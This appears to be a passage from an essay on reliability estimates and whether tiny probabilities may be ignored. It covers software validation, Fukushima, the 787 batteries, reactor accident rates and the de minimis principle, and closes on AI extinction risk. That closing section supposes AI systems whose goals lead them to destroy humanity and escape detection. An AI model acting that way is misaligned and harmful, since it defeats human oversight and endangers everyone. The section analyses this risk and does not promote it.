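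The third approach is redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the computer acts on the majority answer. Suppose each version fails once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the teams make the same mistakes, the hourly probability could be as high as 10⁻². John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

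Testing may not reveal that failures of different software versions are dependent. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour. A century of testing would probably include no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

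Systems that seldom have to act are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, they can test to a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission in about 16 months. This helps with something like a reactor's emergency shutdown system, but not with an aircraft's flight controls.

Looking back on their work after almost 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment, including the software that judges each answer, can be trusted. They still thought their basic message was valid and noted that requirements had become stricter. Sizewell B's protection system needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, while the reactor that followed it in Britain needed 10⁻⁹. They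 also explained that the strongest claim anyone can support depends on the system and the evidence engineers can collect about it, rejecting a common reading of their work that no one can ever support a claim beyond 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand.

### Extending the claim in stages

The most developed answer starts from the idea that a program might contain no serious faults at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, let p be the probability that a program is free of such faults and q its chance of failing on each flight if it is not. The probability of n flights without a failure is

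p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as the number of flights grows, but the first stays the same. If regulators can justify 99% confidence that a program is free of faults, it has at least a 99% chance of running without failure for the whole life of the fleet, however many flights that includes.

Manufacturers need flying experience for the remaining 1%. A clean record supports a useful prediction for roughly ten times as many flights as it covers, so a manufacturer with 1,000 test flights could justify about 10,000 passenger flights, perhaps the first six months of a small fleet. If those go well, they justify a batch about ten times larger, and five such steps lead from 1,000 flights to 100 million. The Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by 2014.

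Rushby and colleagues call this the first scientific explanation of why aviation's software certification works. But it depends on p, and they only proposed experiments to measure p. It takes a long record of successes to reach 99%. By the rule Littlewood and Strigini used, if we start with no opinion about a development method and it succeeds ten times out of ten, its chance of succeeding next time is 11 in 12, or about 92%.

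Researchers have since applied the staged approach to self-driving cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version by Bishop and colleagues in which early deployments are small enough to contain the risk while evidence accumulates. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that road testing alone cannot demonstrate ultra-low rates, and suggests adding a separate safety subsystem simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. Whatever the calculated risk, staging also requires that people be able to bear a failure in an early stage.

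### Fukushima

The Fukushima accident is the best-known case of an event that a safety analysis left out. The heights below show how estimates of the site's tsunami hazard changed.

| Year | Basis | Height above sea level |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Japan Society of Civil Engineers' method, used for the design | 5.4 to 6.1 m |
| 2008 | TEPCO calculation from a model of the tsunami of 869 | About 9 m |
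| 2008 | TEPCO calculation for a magnitude 8.2 earthquake off Fukushima | Up to 15.7 m |
| 2011 | Actual flooding around Units 1 to 4 | Up to about 15 m |

The ground around those four reactors was 10 metres above sea level. According to TEPCO, the 15.7-metre calculation was based on a government research body's 2002 statement that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the offshore trench.

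#### A frequency that nobody calculated

TEPCO left tsunamis out of its core damage frequency of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, rather than including them at a mistaken frequency. The society's 2002 method was deterministic, so it gave a wave height for chosen earthquakes but did not estimate how often the sea would exceed it. The society did not produce a draft probabilistic method until 2009. The National Research Council found that Japan had no guidelines for tsunami PRAs before the accident, and that work on one began in May 2011, two months after it. Guidelines for earthquake PRAs had existed since 2006, when new rules also called for plants to withstand an earthquake expected about once in 10,000 years. Since 2003, the regulator had let operators decide whether to carry out PRAs.

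Even a crude estimate would have kept tsunamis in the analysis. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American research institute, pointed to evidence that large tsunamis had flooded the region about once every 1,000 years. If only one in ten of them would have disabled the plant, the frequency would be 10⁻⁴ per year, a hundred times TEPCO's total for all accidents and far above any screening value in use.

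#### An estimate that nobody acted on

In 2008, TEPCO's managers had an estimate that should have worried them, but they asked the Society of Civil Engineers to review the method and did not raise the plant's defences in the meantime. The Carnegie Endowment reports that TEPCO did not follow up on the calculations and told the regulator about them only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

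The Fukushima accident was a failure of management, and a lower screening cutoff or a better formula would not have prevented it. NAIIC, the Japanese parliament's investigation commission, called it "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a US National Academies committee noted that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima all began with beyond-design-basis events, and it called for fuller use of modern risk assessment in licensing. A PRA that included tsunamis would have corrected the 10⁻⁶ figure, but it is less clear that managers who set aside an estimate of a 15.7-metre wave would have acted on the corrected figure.

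TEPCO's defenders say that the warning looks clearer in hindsight than it did in 2008, when experts disagreed about whether such an earthquake could happen off Fukushima. Japan's Supreme Court found in 2022 that a seawall based on the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the water, because the earthquake was much larger than assumed and the waves came from a different direction. That reasoning holds for a seawall, but the protection from watertight doors and a generator on higher ground would have depended much less on the waves' exact size and direction.

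### Core damage in the world's reactors

Counting accidents across all reactors avoids judging one plant by one event. Commercial power reactors have had severe core damage at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. At Fukushima Daiichi, three of the six reactors had such damage, according to the National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). This list leaves out less severe accidents that melted some fuel, such as those at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. The table uses an assumed 16,000 reactor-years for light-water reactors, which do not include Chernobyl's, out of roughly 20,000 worldwide.

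| What is counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year | About once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, all reactors | 3 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,700 reactor-years |
| Damaged reactors, all reactors | 5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,000 reactor-years |
| Accidents, light-water only | 2 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 8,000 reactor-years |
| Damaged reactors, light-water only | 4 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,000 reactor-years |

#### One event or three?

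Estimates of core damage frequency should count the three Fukushima meltdowns separately, for a total of five. The frequency is a rate per reactor, so multiplying it by reactor-years gives the expected number of damaged reactors, even if several fail together. Some people count Fukushima once because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Because of that shared cause, the meltdowns are not independent pieces of evidence, and the estimate is about as uncertain as one based on three events. For three independent events in 20,000 reactor-years, the 95% range runs from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

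#### Old designs and new ones

The other dispute is over which reactors to pool. Chernobyl's reactor design could surge in power when its cooling water boiled, and the plant had no Western-style containment building. After Three Mile Island, American plant owners changed their control rooms, training and procedures. Defenders of newer plants reasonably object to a figure that treats all these reactors as alike.

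Every accident looks exceptional once investigators have explained it. An analyst who excludes Chernobyl for its design, Three Mile Island for its training and Fukushima for its seawall is left with no accidents, but the same reasoning would exclude any accident. Counting only the newest designs is more consistent but leaves very little data. For a design with 300 reactor-years and no accidents, the upper bound on accident frequency is 10⁻² per year, which is far too high to support a predicted frequency of 10⁻⁶. Pooling designs gives more data, but from reactors less like the one in question.

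#### Comparison with the predictions

If every reactor had the same core damage frequency and accidents were independent, the chance of at least three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would have been as follows.

| Core damage frequency | Expected accidents | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 32% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 8% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | About one in a million |

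The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the frequency of core melts at about one in 20,000 reactor-years (second row of the table). The record is somewhat worse but does not refute that estimate. The record is very hard to reconcile with an average of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the benchmark that many countries now use, and practically rules out an average of 10⁻⁶.

The average can still hide a wide spread, since a few dangerous reactors could account for most of the accidents while the rest really are at 10⁻⁵ or lower. The comparison is also a little unfair for PRAs that cover only internal events, which exclude tsunamis. But it is fair when someone quotes a figure from such a PRA as the chance of a meltdown.

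### The Boeing 787 batteries

The 787 was the first large airliner with permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. Boeing predicted that a battery cell would vent, releasing gas or smoke, about once in 10 million flight hours, which is the limit for a hazardous failure condition. The prediction proved badly wrong within months.

On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a parked Japan Airlines 787 in Boston. Nine days later, a battery failure forced an All Nippon Airways 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan. Nobody died. In *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, noted that the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours by then. At the predicted rate, the expected number of events was

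52,000 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 0.005

and the chance of two or more was about one in 74,000. The observed rate, 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, was nearly 400 times the prediction.

That ratio probably exaggerates the error, because the count stops just after the second event, when regulators grounded the aircraft. The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three events in less than 250,000 flight hours, a rate still about 120 times the predicted one.

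#### How the estimate went wrong

GS Yuasa, the battery manufacturer, estimated a failure rate for the Boeing 787's cells from its record with about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, none of which had failed. In AIN's *Boeing, FAA Describe 787 Battery Certification Process* (2013), Boeing's Mike Sinnett described this experience as "millions of operating hours" and said that Boeing could not account for every possible way a cell might short-circuit.

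Such a record can prove little, as the 3/T bound shows. If the industrial cells had run for 10 million cell-hours in total, the upper bound for one cell would be 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Each aircraft battery has eight cells, so its bound would be 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 24 times the predicted rate.

But a short record cannot be the whole explanation. With two such batteries on each aircraft, the bound would be about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, and the failure rate over the first 52,000 hours was eight times that. The industrial record may not have applied to aircraft. The NTSB accepted that GS Yuasa's method was normal practice for components under similar stress, but it found no documented comparison between the industrial cells' working conditions and the aircraft's. Investigators who visited the factory also found that its process could leave debris and wrinkles inside cells that its inspections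 could miss.

Boeing also underestimated the consequences. Its engineers identified overcharging as the only known way for a battery to catch fire and designed protection to make overcharging extremely improbable. They assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would make only that cell vent. Their main evidence was a single test in 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell of a prototype battery. The battery was not at its maximum operating temperature, and its case was not electrically grounded, although it would be on the aircraft. In Boston, overheating spread from one cell to the other seven. When Japanese investigators later repeated the nail test on three batteries, overheating spread between cells in the two grounded batteries but not in the ungrounded one.

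So the 10⁻⁹ limit for a battery fire applied to overcharging, which was the wrong cause. No improvement in the overcharge calculation would have revealed the danger, because nearly all the risk lay in the possibility that the argument was wrong. Ord and colleagues describe this problem in general terms.

Boeing's redesign included better insulation between cells and a steel enclosure that vents smoke outside the aircraft, so it relied less on predicting how often cells fail. When a cell vented in a parked 787 in Tokyo in January 2014, the damage stayed inside the battery.

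### Why airliners are still so safe

Although estimates can be this wrong, aircraft systems have done much better than British regulators originally required. The rate of fatal airliner accidents from all causes is now about equal to the rate the regulators allowed for system failures alone, and system failures are the main cause of only a small share of those accidents.

This record is strong evidence that the overall process works, but it does not confirm the limit for any single failure condition. If the A320 family's 62 million flights averaged two hours and a particular condition never occurred, the upper bound on its rate is 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 24 times the limit.

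In *Rational Accidents* (2024), John Downer, a sociologist who studies high-risk technologies, agrees with the software researchers that no test or model can establish a rate of 10⁻⁹ in advance. He argues that manufacturers achieve such low rates mainly by changing their designs slowly and learning from service. Airliners of different generations have much in common, thousands of them fly every day, and investigators study each failure in detail. Engineers correct the faults they find and keep the rest of the design. On this view, the safety that the calculations describe came largely from this experience, so an industry that copied the calculations without the experience would not get the same result. Downer's main example is nuclear power, which has a few hundred reactors of many designs and very few accidents to learn from.

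Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 1993 that some products are extremely reliable. They listed simplicity and small changes from trusted designs among the reasons an engineer might believe this about a product beforehand.

The 787's batteries fit Downer's account well, since they were a new technology and failed soon after entering service. The Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an old design, also fits it well. Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and assumed that pilots would respond correctly if the software activated by mistake. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

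It is hard to tell how much calculation has contributed to airliner safety, because every modern airliner has had both service experience and a formal safety assessment. Analysts looking for combinations of failures that might reach 10⁻⁹ find shared power supplies and hidden faults, and designers remove them. This improves safety even if the final number is wrong by a factor of 100. The ban on catastrophic single failures also helps, and it does not depend on a number. Several new types, including the Boeing 777 and the Airbus A350, flew for years without a fatal crash. Their own service experience does not easily explain this, though they inherited a great deal from earlier aircraft.

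Downer argues that borrowing aviation's figure for a frequency cutoff depends on having a record that partly supports such a low estimate. A manufacturer of a familiar machine with a large fleet can point to such a record, but someone assessing a new machine, or an accident that must not happen even once, cannot.

### What a few failures say about all the excluded events

Well-known failures such as those at Fukushima and on the 787 cannot show what share of exclusions were mistakes, because nobody investigates the thousands of excluded hazards that never occurred.

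Suppose analysts have screened out 10,000 hazards across many plants, each at an estimated 10⁻⁷ per year. Suppose 99% of the estimates are right, and the other 1% should have been 10⁻⁴.

| Group | Hazards | True frequency of each | Combined frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates | 9,900 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 |
| Wrong estimates | 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.010 |

If 99% of estimates are right but the rest are so low that the combined frequency of events is eleven times what the analysts calculated, about ten of every eleven events will come from the wrong estimates. Investigators will therefore nearly always find a serious error, and the public may conclude that such estimates are worthless, even though almost all of them were right. A few failures are poor evidence about the typical estimate but much better evidence about the combined frequency, provided that someone knows how many hazards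 were on the list and for how long.

To test the estimates fairly, analysts would need to record every excluded event with its estimated frequency and then count how many occurred. In the example, they would expect 0.02 events in 20 years. Two events in that time would be strong evidence that the total estimated frequency was too low, even if nobody could say beforehand which estimates were wrong.

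Smaller incidents provide evidence sooner. The National Research Council describes a Nuclear Regulatory Commission programme that uses plant models to study accident precursors, events that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. The 787's batteries had precursors too. One battery caught fire during a laboratory test in 2006, and a cell vented during another test in 2009. The manufacturers changed the design both times, but the NTSB found that neither the later tests nor the safety assessment had ruled out a fire spreading from a single short circuit.

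## When a small probability may be ignored

Even when an estimate of one in a million is correct, someone has to decide whether to ignore a chance that small. The de minimis principle is the view that people may ignore probabilities below some small value when making decisions. Risk managers took the name from a legal maxim, *de minimis non curat lex*, which the philosopher Martin Smith translates as "the law does not concern itself with trifles".

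### Buffon and Borel

In a 1777 essay, the French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon proposed the best-known early threshold, under which any fear or hope with a probability below one in 10,000 should count as zero. He reasoned that people fear death more than anything else, yet a healthy man of 56 does not worry that he will die within the next 24 hours. According to mortality tables, the odds against his dying in that time were 10,189 to 1. *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010) provides an English translation of the essay.

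The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli approved of the method but thought the figure should be closer to one in 100,000, because the tables include people who are already ill and do fear death. The historian Edward Gibbon objected to the method itself in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings* (1796). He asked whether anyone would feel easy holding one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery to choose who would die at once. He thought people are calm about the chance of dying today because they don't think about it.

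Buffon's own lottery example also counts against him. A man buys one ticket a day in a lottery with one prize and 10,000 blanks. Buffon calls the man's hope of winning zero and offers to bet him, at even odds, that he will die before he wins. The bet is roughly fair because the two events are about equally likely each day. But if the man keeps playing, one of these events is certain to happen, even though Buffon treats the daily probability of each as zero. Over a year, the 56-year-old's daily risk adds up to about a 3.5% chance of death, and Buffon's argument gives no reason to measure risk by the day rather than by the year.

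In the 1940s the French mathematician Émile Borel stated a "single law of chance", which holds that "events whose probability is sufficiently small never occur". *Can Emil Borel's "Single Law of Chance" be used in the Origins debate?* (2014), a blog post, quotes the passage from his book *Probability and Life*. Borel admitted that the law lacks precision but thought it certainly applied to some events, such as a typist reproducing Goethe's complete works by hitting keys at random. He also suggested limits that allow for the number of people exposed, about 10⁻⁶ for one person and 10⁻¹⁵ for all of humanity.

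Taken literally, the law is false. Every exact sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, yet one of them occurs whenever someone tosses a coin 1,000 times. The law is plausible only for events that someone could describe simply beforehand, such as 1,000 heads in a row. It also applies to predictions rather than decisions. A homeowner can confidently predict that the house will not burn down this year and still sensibly insure it.

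### Expected value and fanaticism

Philosophers today defend the principle mainly because of a problem with expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The standard theory of rational choice recommends the option with the highest expected value. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* uses a choice between charities to illustrate the problem.

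| Charity | Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Certain | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| C | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| Z | 10⁻²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 10 |

Many people would choose B over A. The same reasoning favours Z over A, so a donor should let one person die for a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving others. If people had made one donation to charity Z every second since the Big Bang, the chance that any donation had saved anyone would be about one in 230 million.

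Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the view that any good outcome is worth giving up for any chance above zero of a much better one, provided the better one is good enough. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, also applies the term to bad outcomes, where it means making large sacrifices to reduce the chance of an extreme disaster very slightly.

The best-known case is "Pascal's mugging", which Nick Bostrom published in 2009, building on informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In the version given by Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, a stranger asks you for a small amount of money and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in another dimension. Suppose you think there is a one in a trillion chance that he can do it. Your expected gain is

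10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁶ happy days

or about 2,700 years, so you should pay. If you say that one in a trillion is too generous, the stranger can promise more days.

You could resist by becoming more sceptical as the promise grows. If you think an offer ten times as large is at least ten times less likely to be honest, the stranger gains nothing by raising it. This is a sensible response to the stranger, but it does not help with charity Z, where the probability is given.

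### The case for discounting

In the early eighteenth century, before Buffon's essay, Daniel's cousin Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. He was responding to a puzzle he had devised, the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* shows, each possible length adds $1 to the expected prize, so the total is infinite, although few people would pay much to play. If the player applies Buffon's threshold and ignores any game longer than 13 tosses, the game is worth $13.

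Nicholas Smith argues in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) that rationality does not require anyone to take account of outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. According to Kosonen, Smith thinks people may discount very small probabilities to zero, while Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), thinks they should. Monton's main reason is that people who maximize expected utility will, in some situations, almost certainly end up poor and close to death when they could have avoided it.

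This is a strong argument because it weakens a common reason for using expected value. Over many similar gambles, the average result will very probably be close to the expected value, so maximizing expected value will very probably do best. But Kosonen points out that if the chance of success is small enough, maximizing expected value will almost certainly do worse, even over a very long run. Someone who accepts expected value only because it works in the long run should therefore not use it to evaluate charity Z.

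Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason: evidence is rarely precise enough to fix the probability of a very improbable outcome. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish 10⁻²⁶ from 10⁻³⁰. This is a good reason to distrust a very low estimate, but it doesn't always favour rounding down, because doubts about the estimate can also raise it, as Ord and colleagues' formula shows.

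### Problems with a threshold

A rule that ignores improbable outcomes must define what counts as one outcome. In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) imagines a game that picks a whole number at random, from −1 to some large number, and pays that many dollars. If the largest number is 99,998, there are 100,000 possible results, the average prize is about $50,000, and the worst result is a loss of $1. But each result has a probability of one in 100,000, so a player who ignores every result less likely than Buffon's threshold has no reason to play.

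If the player combines the results into groups, such as "a gain of more than $1,000", the decision depends on the grouping, just as an analyst could drop or keep the same pipe breaks by listing them separately or together. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a better rule, tail discounting. The player ranks the results from worst to best and ignores only the two ends, each with a total probability below the threshold, except to break ties. In Pruss's game, this removes about ten results at each end and hardly changes the game's value.

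#### Where to put the threshold

Tail discounting still needs a number. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, followed Buffon's approach but started from a different fact about fear.

| Proposer | Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A healthy man of 56 does not fear dying today |
| Daniel Bernoulli | 1 in 100,000 | The same, but for people who are not ill |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Nobody loses sleep over the difference in daily risk between ages 37 and 47 |
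| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Each person may choose, within reason |

An old actuarial treatise, *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, compared Buffon's fraction with Condorcet's and called any such fraction arbitrary. The choice of threshold matters because options on either side of it get completely different treatment. Beckstead and Thomas note that, under tail discounting, creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one with a probability just above it.

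The philosopher Martin Peterson replies that the threshold can be vague, and that some probabilities, such as a lifetime risk of 10⁻¹², are clearly below it. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) answer in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that whether even this risk can be ignored depends on how many people face it. In a population of 10²⁰, a 10⁻¹² risk of death per person would mean about 100 million deaths.

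#### Risks that add up

If the threshold has to depend on the context, somebody must choose the context. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that the principle works badly whether it is applied to each group separately or to the whole population. Suppose a risk is negligible for each town but will almost certainly kill someone in the country as a whole. If each town applies the principle separately, every town ignores the risk, and together they ignore a nearly certain death. If a regulator applies it to the whole population over time, the regulator has to predict every other risk people will face, including from chemicals not yet introduced. Nobody can do that, so the principle no longer saves effort.

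Kosonen gives a case with the same structure, in which someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement. Each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will probably hit somebody. If each person ignores their own risk, the shot seems to benefit everyone.

Small risks also add up over a person's life. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, warns that views that dismiss long shots tend to undermine ordinary precautions such as seatbelts and safer reactors. A ten-mile drive in the United States carries roughly a one in ten million risk of death, so a driver using Buffon's threshold would never fasten a seatbelt. Yet across 50,000 such drives, the risk is about 0.5%. Monton's threshold is low enough that a driver using it would not ignore the risk of a single drive.

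#### Free improvements and changes of mind

Lundgren and Stefánsson's other main objection applies to ignoring small risks completely. Suppose a committee has to choose between two playground paints that are identical except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child will visit is below the threshold, the principle rates the paints as equally good, although one is plainly better. A defender can use ignored risks to break ties, but if the safer paint costs a cent more, there is no tie to break and the principle favors the other paint.

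Kosonen thinks money pumps, which are sequences of choices that lead a person to a sure loss, may be the most challenging problem for discounting small probabilities. Suppose you hold ticket B in a two-stage lottery and can later swap it for ticket A. You have a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the second stage, and your threshold is Buffon's.

| Ticket | Prize | Chance of winning, before stage one | Chance of winning, after reaching stage two |
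|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| B | $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |

Before the first stage, ticket A's chance of winning is below the threshold, so you ignore it and prefer ticket B. If you reach the second stage, A's chance is above the threshold, and you will want to swap B for A. You can foresee this, so you would pay now to prevent the swap, even though you could keep B for free by declining it.

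Martin Smith has tried to rescue the principle by basing the threshold on how abnormal an event would be instead of how improbable it is. A lottery win is improbable but not abnormal in this sense, because it needs no special explanation. Lundgren and Stefánsson gave three arguments against this version in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023), and Smith replied to them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

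### Every theory has a serious cost

Expected value also has serious problems, so these objections don't settle the matter. Beckstead and Thomas show that no theory avoids serious problems. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and you will almost certainly die that night.

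| Type of theory | What it implies about the swaps |
|---|---|
| Reckless | You should accept all 50,000 |
| Timid | You may refuse one of them, however much the devil increases the payoff |
| Non-transitive | Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first |

Reckless theories are fanatical. They also have trouble with infinite rewards, since they imply that any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, is better than any certain finite payoff. Money pumps are another problem for them, and Kosonen describes one that works on people who value the St. Petersburg game above any finite prize.

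Discounting small probabilities is a timid theory, and so is setting an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. Suppose a coin toss gives you 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If the value of 10¹⁰ years is already close to the upper limit, you should refuse to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years if doing so adds one second of misery on tails.

Beckstead and Thomas also show that timid theories make choices depend on events nobody can influence. Creating a trillion times more good lives with a trillion times greater probability seems obviously better. But a timid theory can imply that it isn't better if a distant galaxy might also contain good lives, even though the choice doesn't affect that galaxy.

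They leave aside the third type of theory, which gives up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Most people would find that hard to accept. The result means that an objection to discounting is not by itself a reason to prefer expected value, though it does not show that discounting is correct.

### The regulator's reason

A regulator can justify a cutoff without claiming that small probabilities have no weight, because analysts have limited time. Suppose an accident has a frequency of 10⁻⁸ per year at a plant that will run for 40 years. At $10 million per death avoided, eliminating an accident that would kill 100 people is worth

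4 × 10⁻⁷ × 100 × $10 million = $400

so a $100,000 study would be a waste of money. For an accident that would kill a million people, the figure is $4 million, and the study could easily pay for itself.

Regulators may also need a cutoff because, as Fiksel notes in *De Minimis Risk*, American statutes often contain absolute requirements that nobody can realistically meet. One statute banned any colour additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. In 1987 a federal court held that the ban had no exception for trivial risks, even for a dye with an estimated lifetime cancer risk of at most one in 19 billion.

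Several of the philosophical objections hardly affect the practical reason for ignoring small probabilities, which is that analysts have to stop somewhere. The exact stopping point is arbitrary, but that matters little as long as the events near it could not do enormous harm. Money pumps are not a problem either, because a regulator who still gives an excluded event some weight can reopen the analysis when the evidence changes.

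The playground example matters only if a cutoff also excuses people from taking cheap precautions. Limited time is a reason to skip an expensive study, but not to refuse a cheap precaution that someone has already identified. A committee can choose the safer paint without studying the other one in detail. But the owner of the gas tank labelled "incredible" did not have to consider a $40,000 valve that was worth more than it cost.

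The objections about description and accumulation apply in full, since analysts can split one hazard into many or drop hundreds of small ones whatever their reason for having a cutoff. But Lundgren and Stefánsson are too pessimistic about the remedy. A limit on the combined risk of everything screened out, like the one for fires in nuclear plants, requires only rough upper estimates, not a forecast of the whole economy. Such a limit doesn't cover every risk, since a family living near the plant faces risks from many other sources that no one adds up. The risk researchers Terje Aven and Ibsen Chi Seif have defended the principle as useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren responded to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022).

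Fanaticism, in which tiny probabilities of enormous losses dominate a decision, is not a problem in practice as long as the possible loss is limited. If the worst outcome is the death of all 8 billion people now alive, a probability of 10⁻¹² means 0.008 expected deaths, so an expected value calculation gives it little weight. The limit is much higher if future generations count. Even without them, a probability of 10⁻⁷ means 800 expected deaths, which would justify a great deal of analysis.

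A regulator who wanted to ignore that 10⁻⁷ chance would have to argue that so small a probability has no weight at all, since limited time would not be a valid reason. Monton's threshold is 200 million times lower, so it would not support this argument. Buffon's threshold would support it, but would also justify driving without a seatbelt.

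## The argument that catastrophic AI outcomes are too unlikely to address

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade.

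People who think governments should not act on warnings of AI catastrophe give three arguments. The first is that the evidence shows the probability is low. The second is that nobody can estimate the probability well enough to guide policy. The third is that acting on the warnings would be a case of Pascal's mugging, in which an enormous stake lets a tiny probability control a decision. The first two conflict, because someone who thinks the probability cannot be estimated has no basis for calling it low.

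### Is the probability low?

The best case for a low probability is that many things would have to go wrong together. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four layers of protection. Humanity survives if:

- scientists never manage to build extremely powerful AI;
- governments ban it;
- the systems' goals do not lead them to destroy humanity; or
- people can reliably detect and disable any system that would.

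AI destroys humanity only if all four layers fail, so the probability that it does is the product of the four layers' failure probabilities, each conditional on the earlier layers having failed.

| Chance that each layer works | Probability of destruction |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 10% | 66% |

Cappelen and colleagues consider the first row too optimistic and argue that the probability of destruction over the next few thousand years is at least 5%. They count the loss of all meaningful human choice as destruction.

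Sceptics have reasons to be confident in several of the layers. On the first layer, a reply to the online essay *The basic argument for AI safety* puts the chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) at much less than 1% in any given decade. On the third, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

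Killing everyone would also be difficult. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) expects superintelligence eventually but says he has never seen a sophisticated account of how a hostile one would kill the whole species. Other sceptics add that millions of people live in remote places and that people would fight back. These are good reasons to think extinction is less likely than a lesser catastrophe, but they do little to show that an attack that kills a billion people is unlikely.

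*Red teaming existential risk from AI* points out that the base rate of human extinction is zero, but calls this only a mild comfort. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years, so the 3/T rule puts an upper bound of roughly 10⁻⁵ per year on the rate of extinction from natural causes. That record provides almost no evidence about the risk from AI, which did not exist for nearly all of that time.

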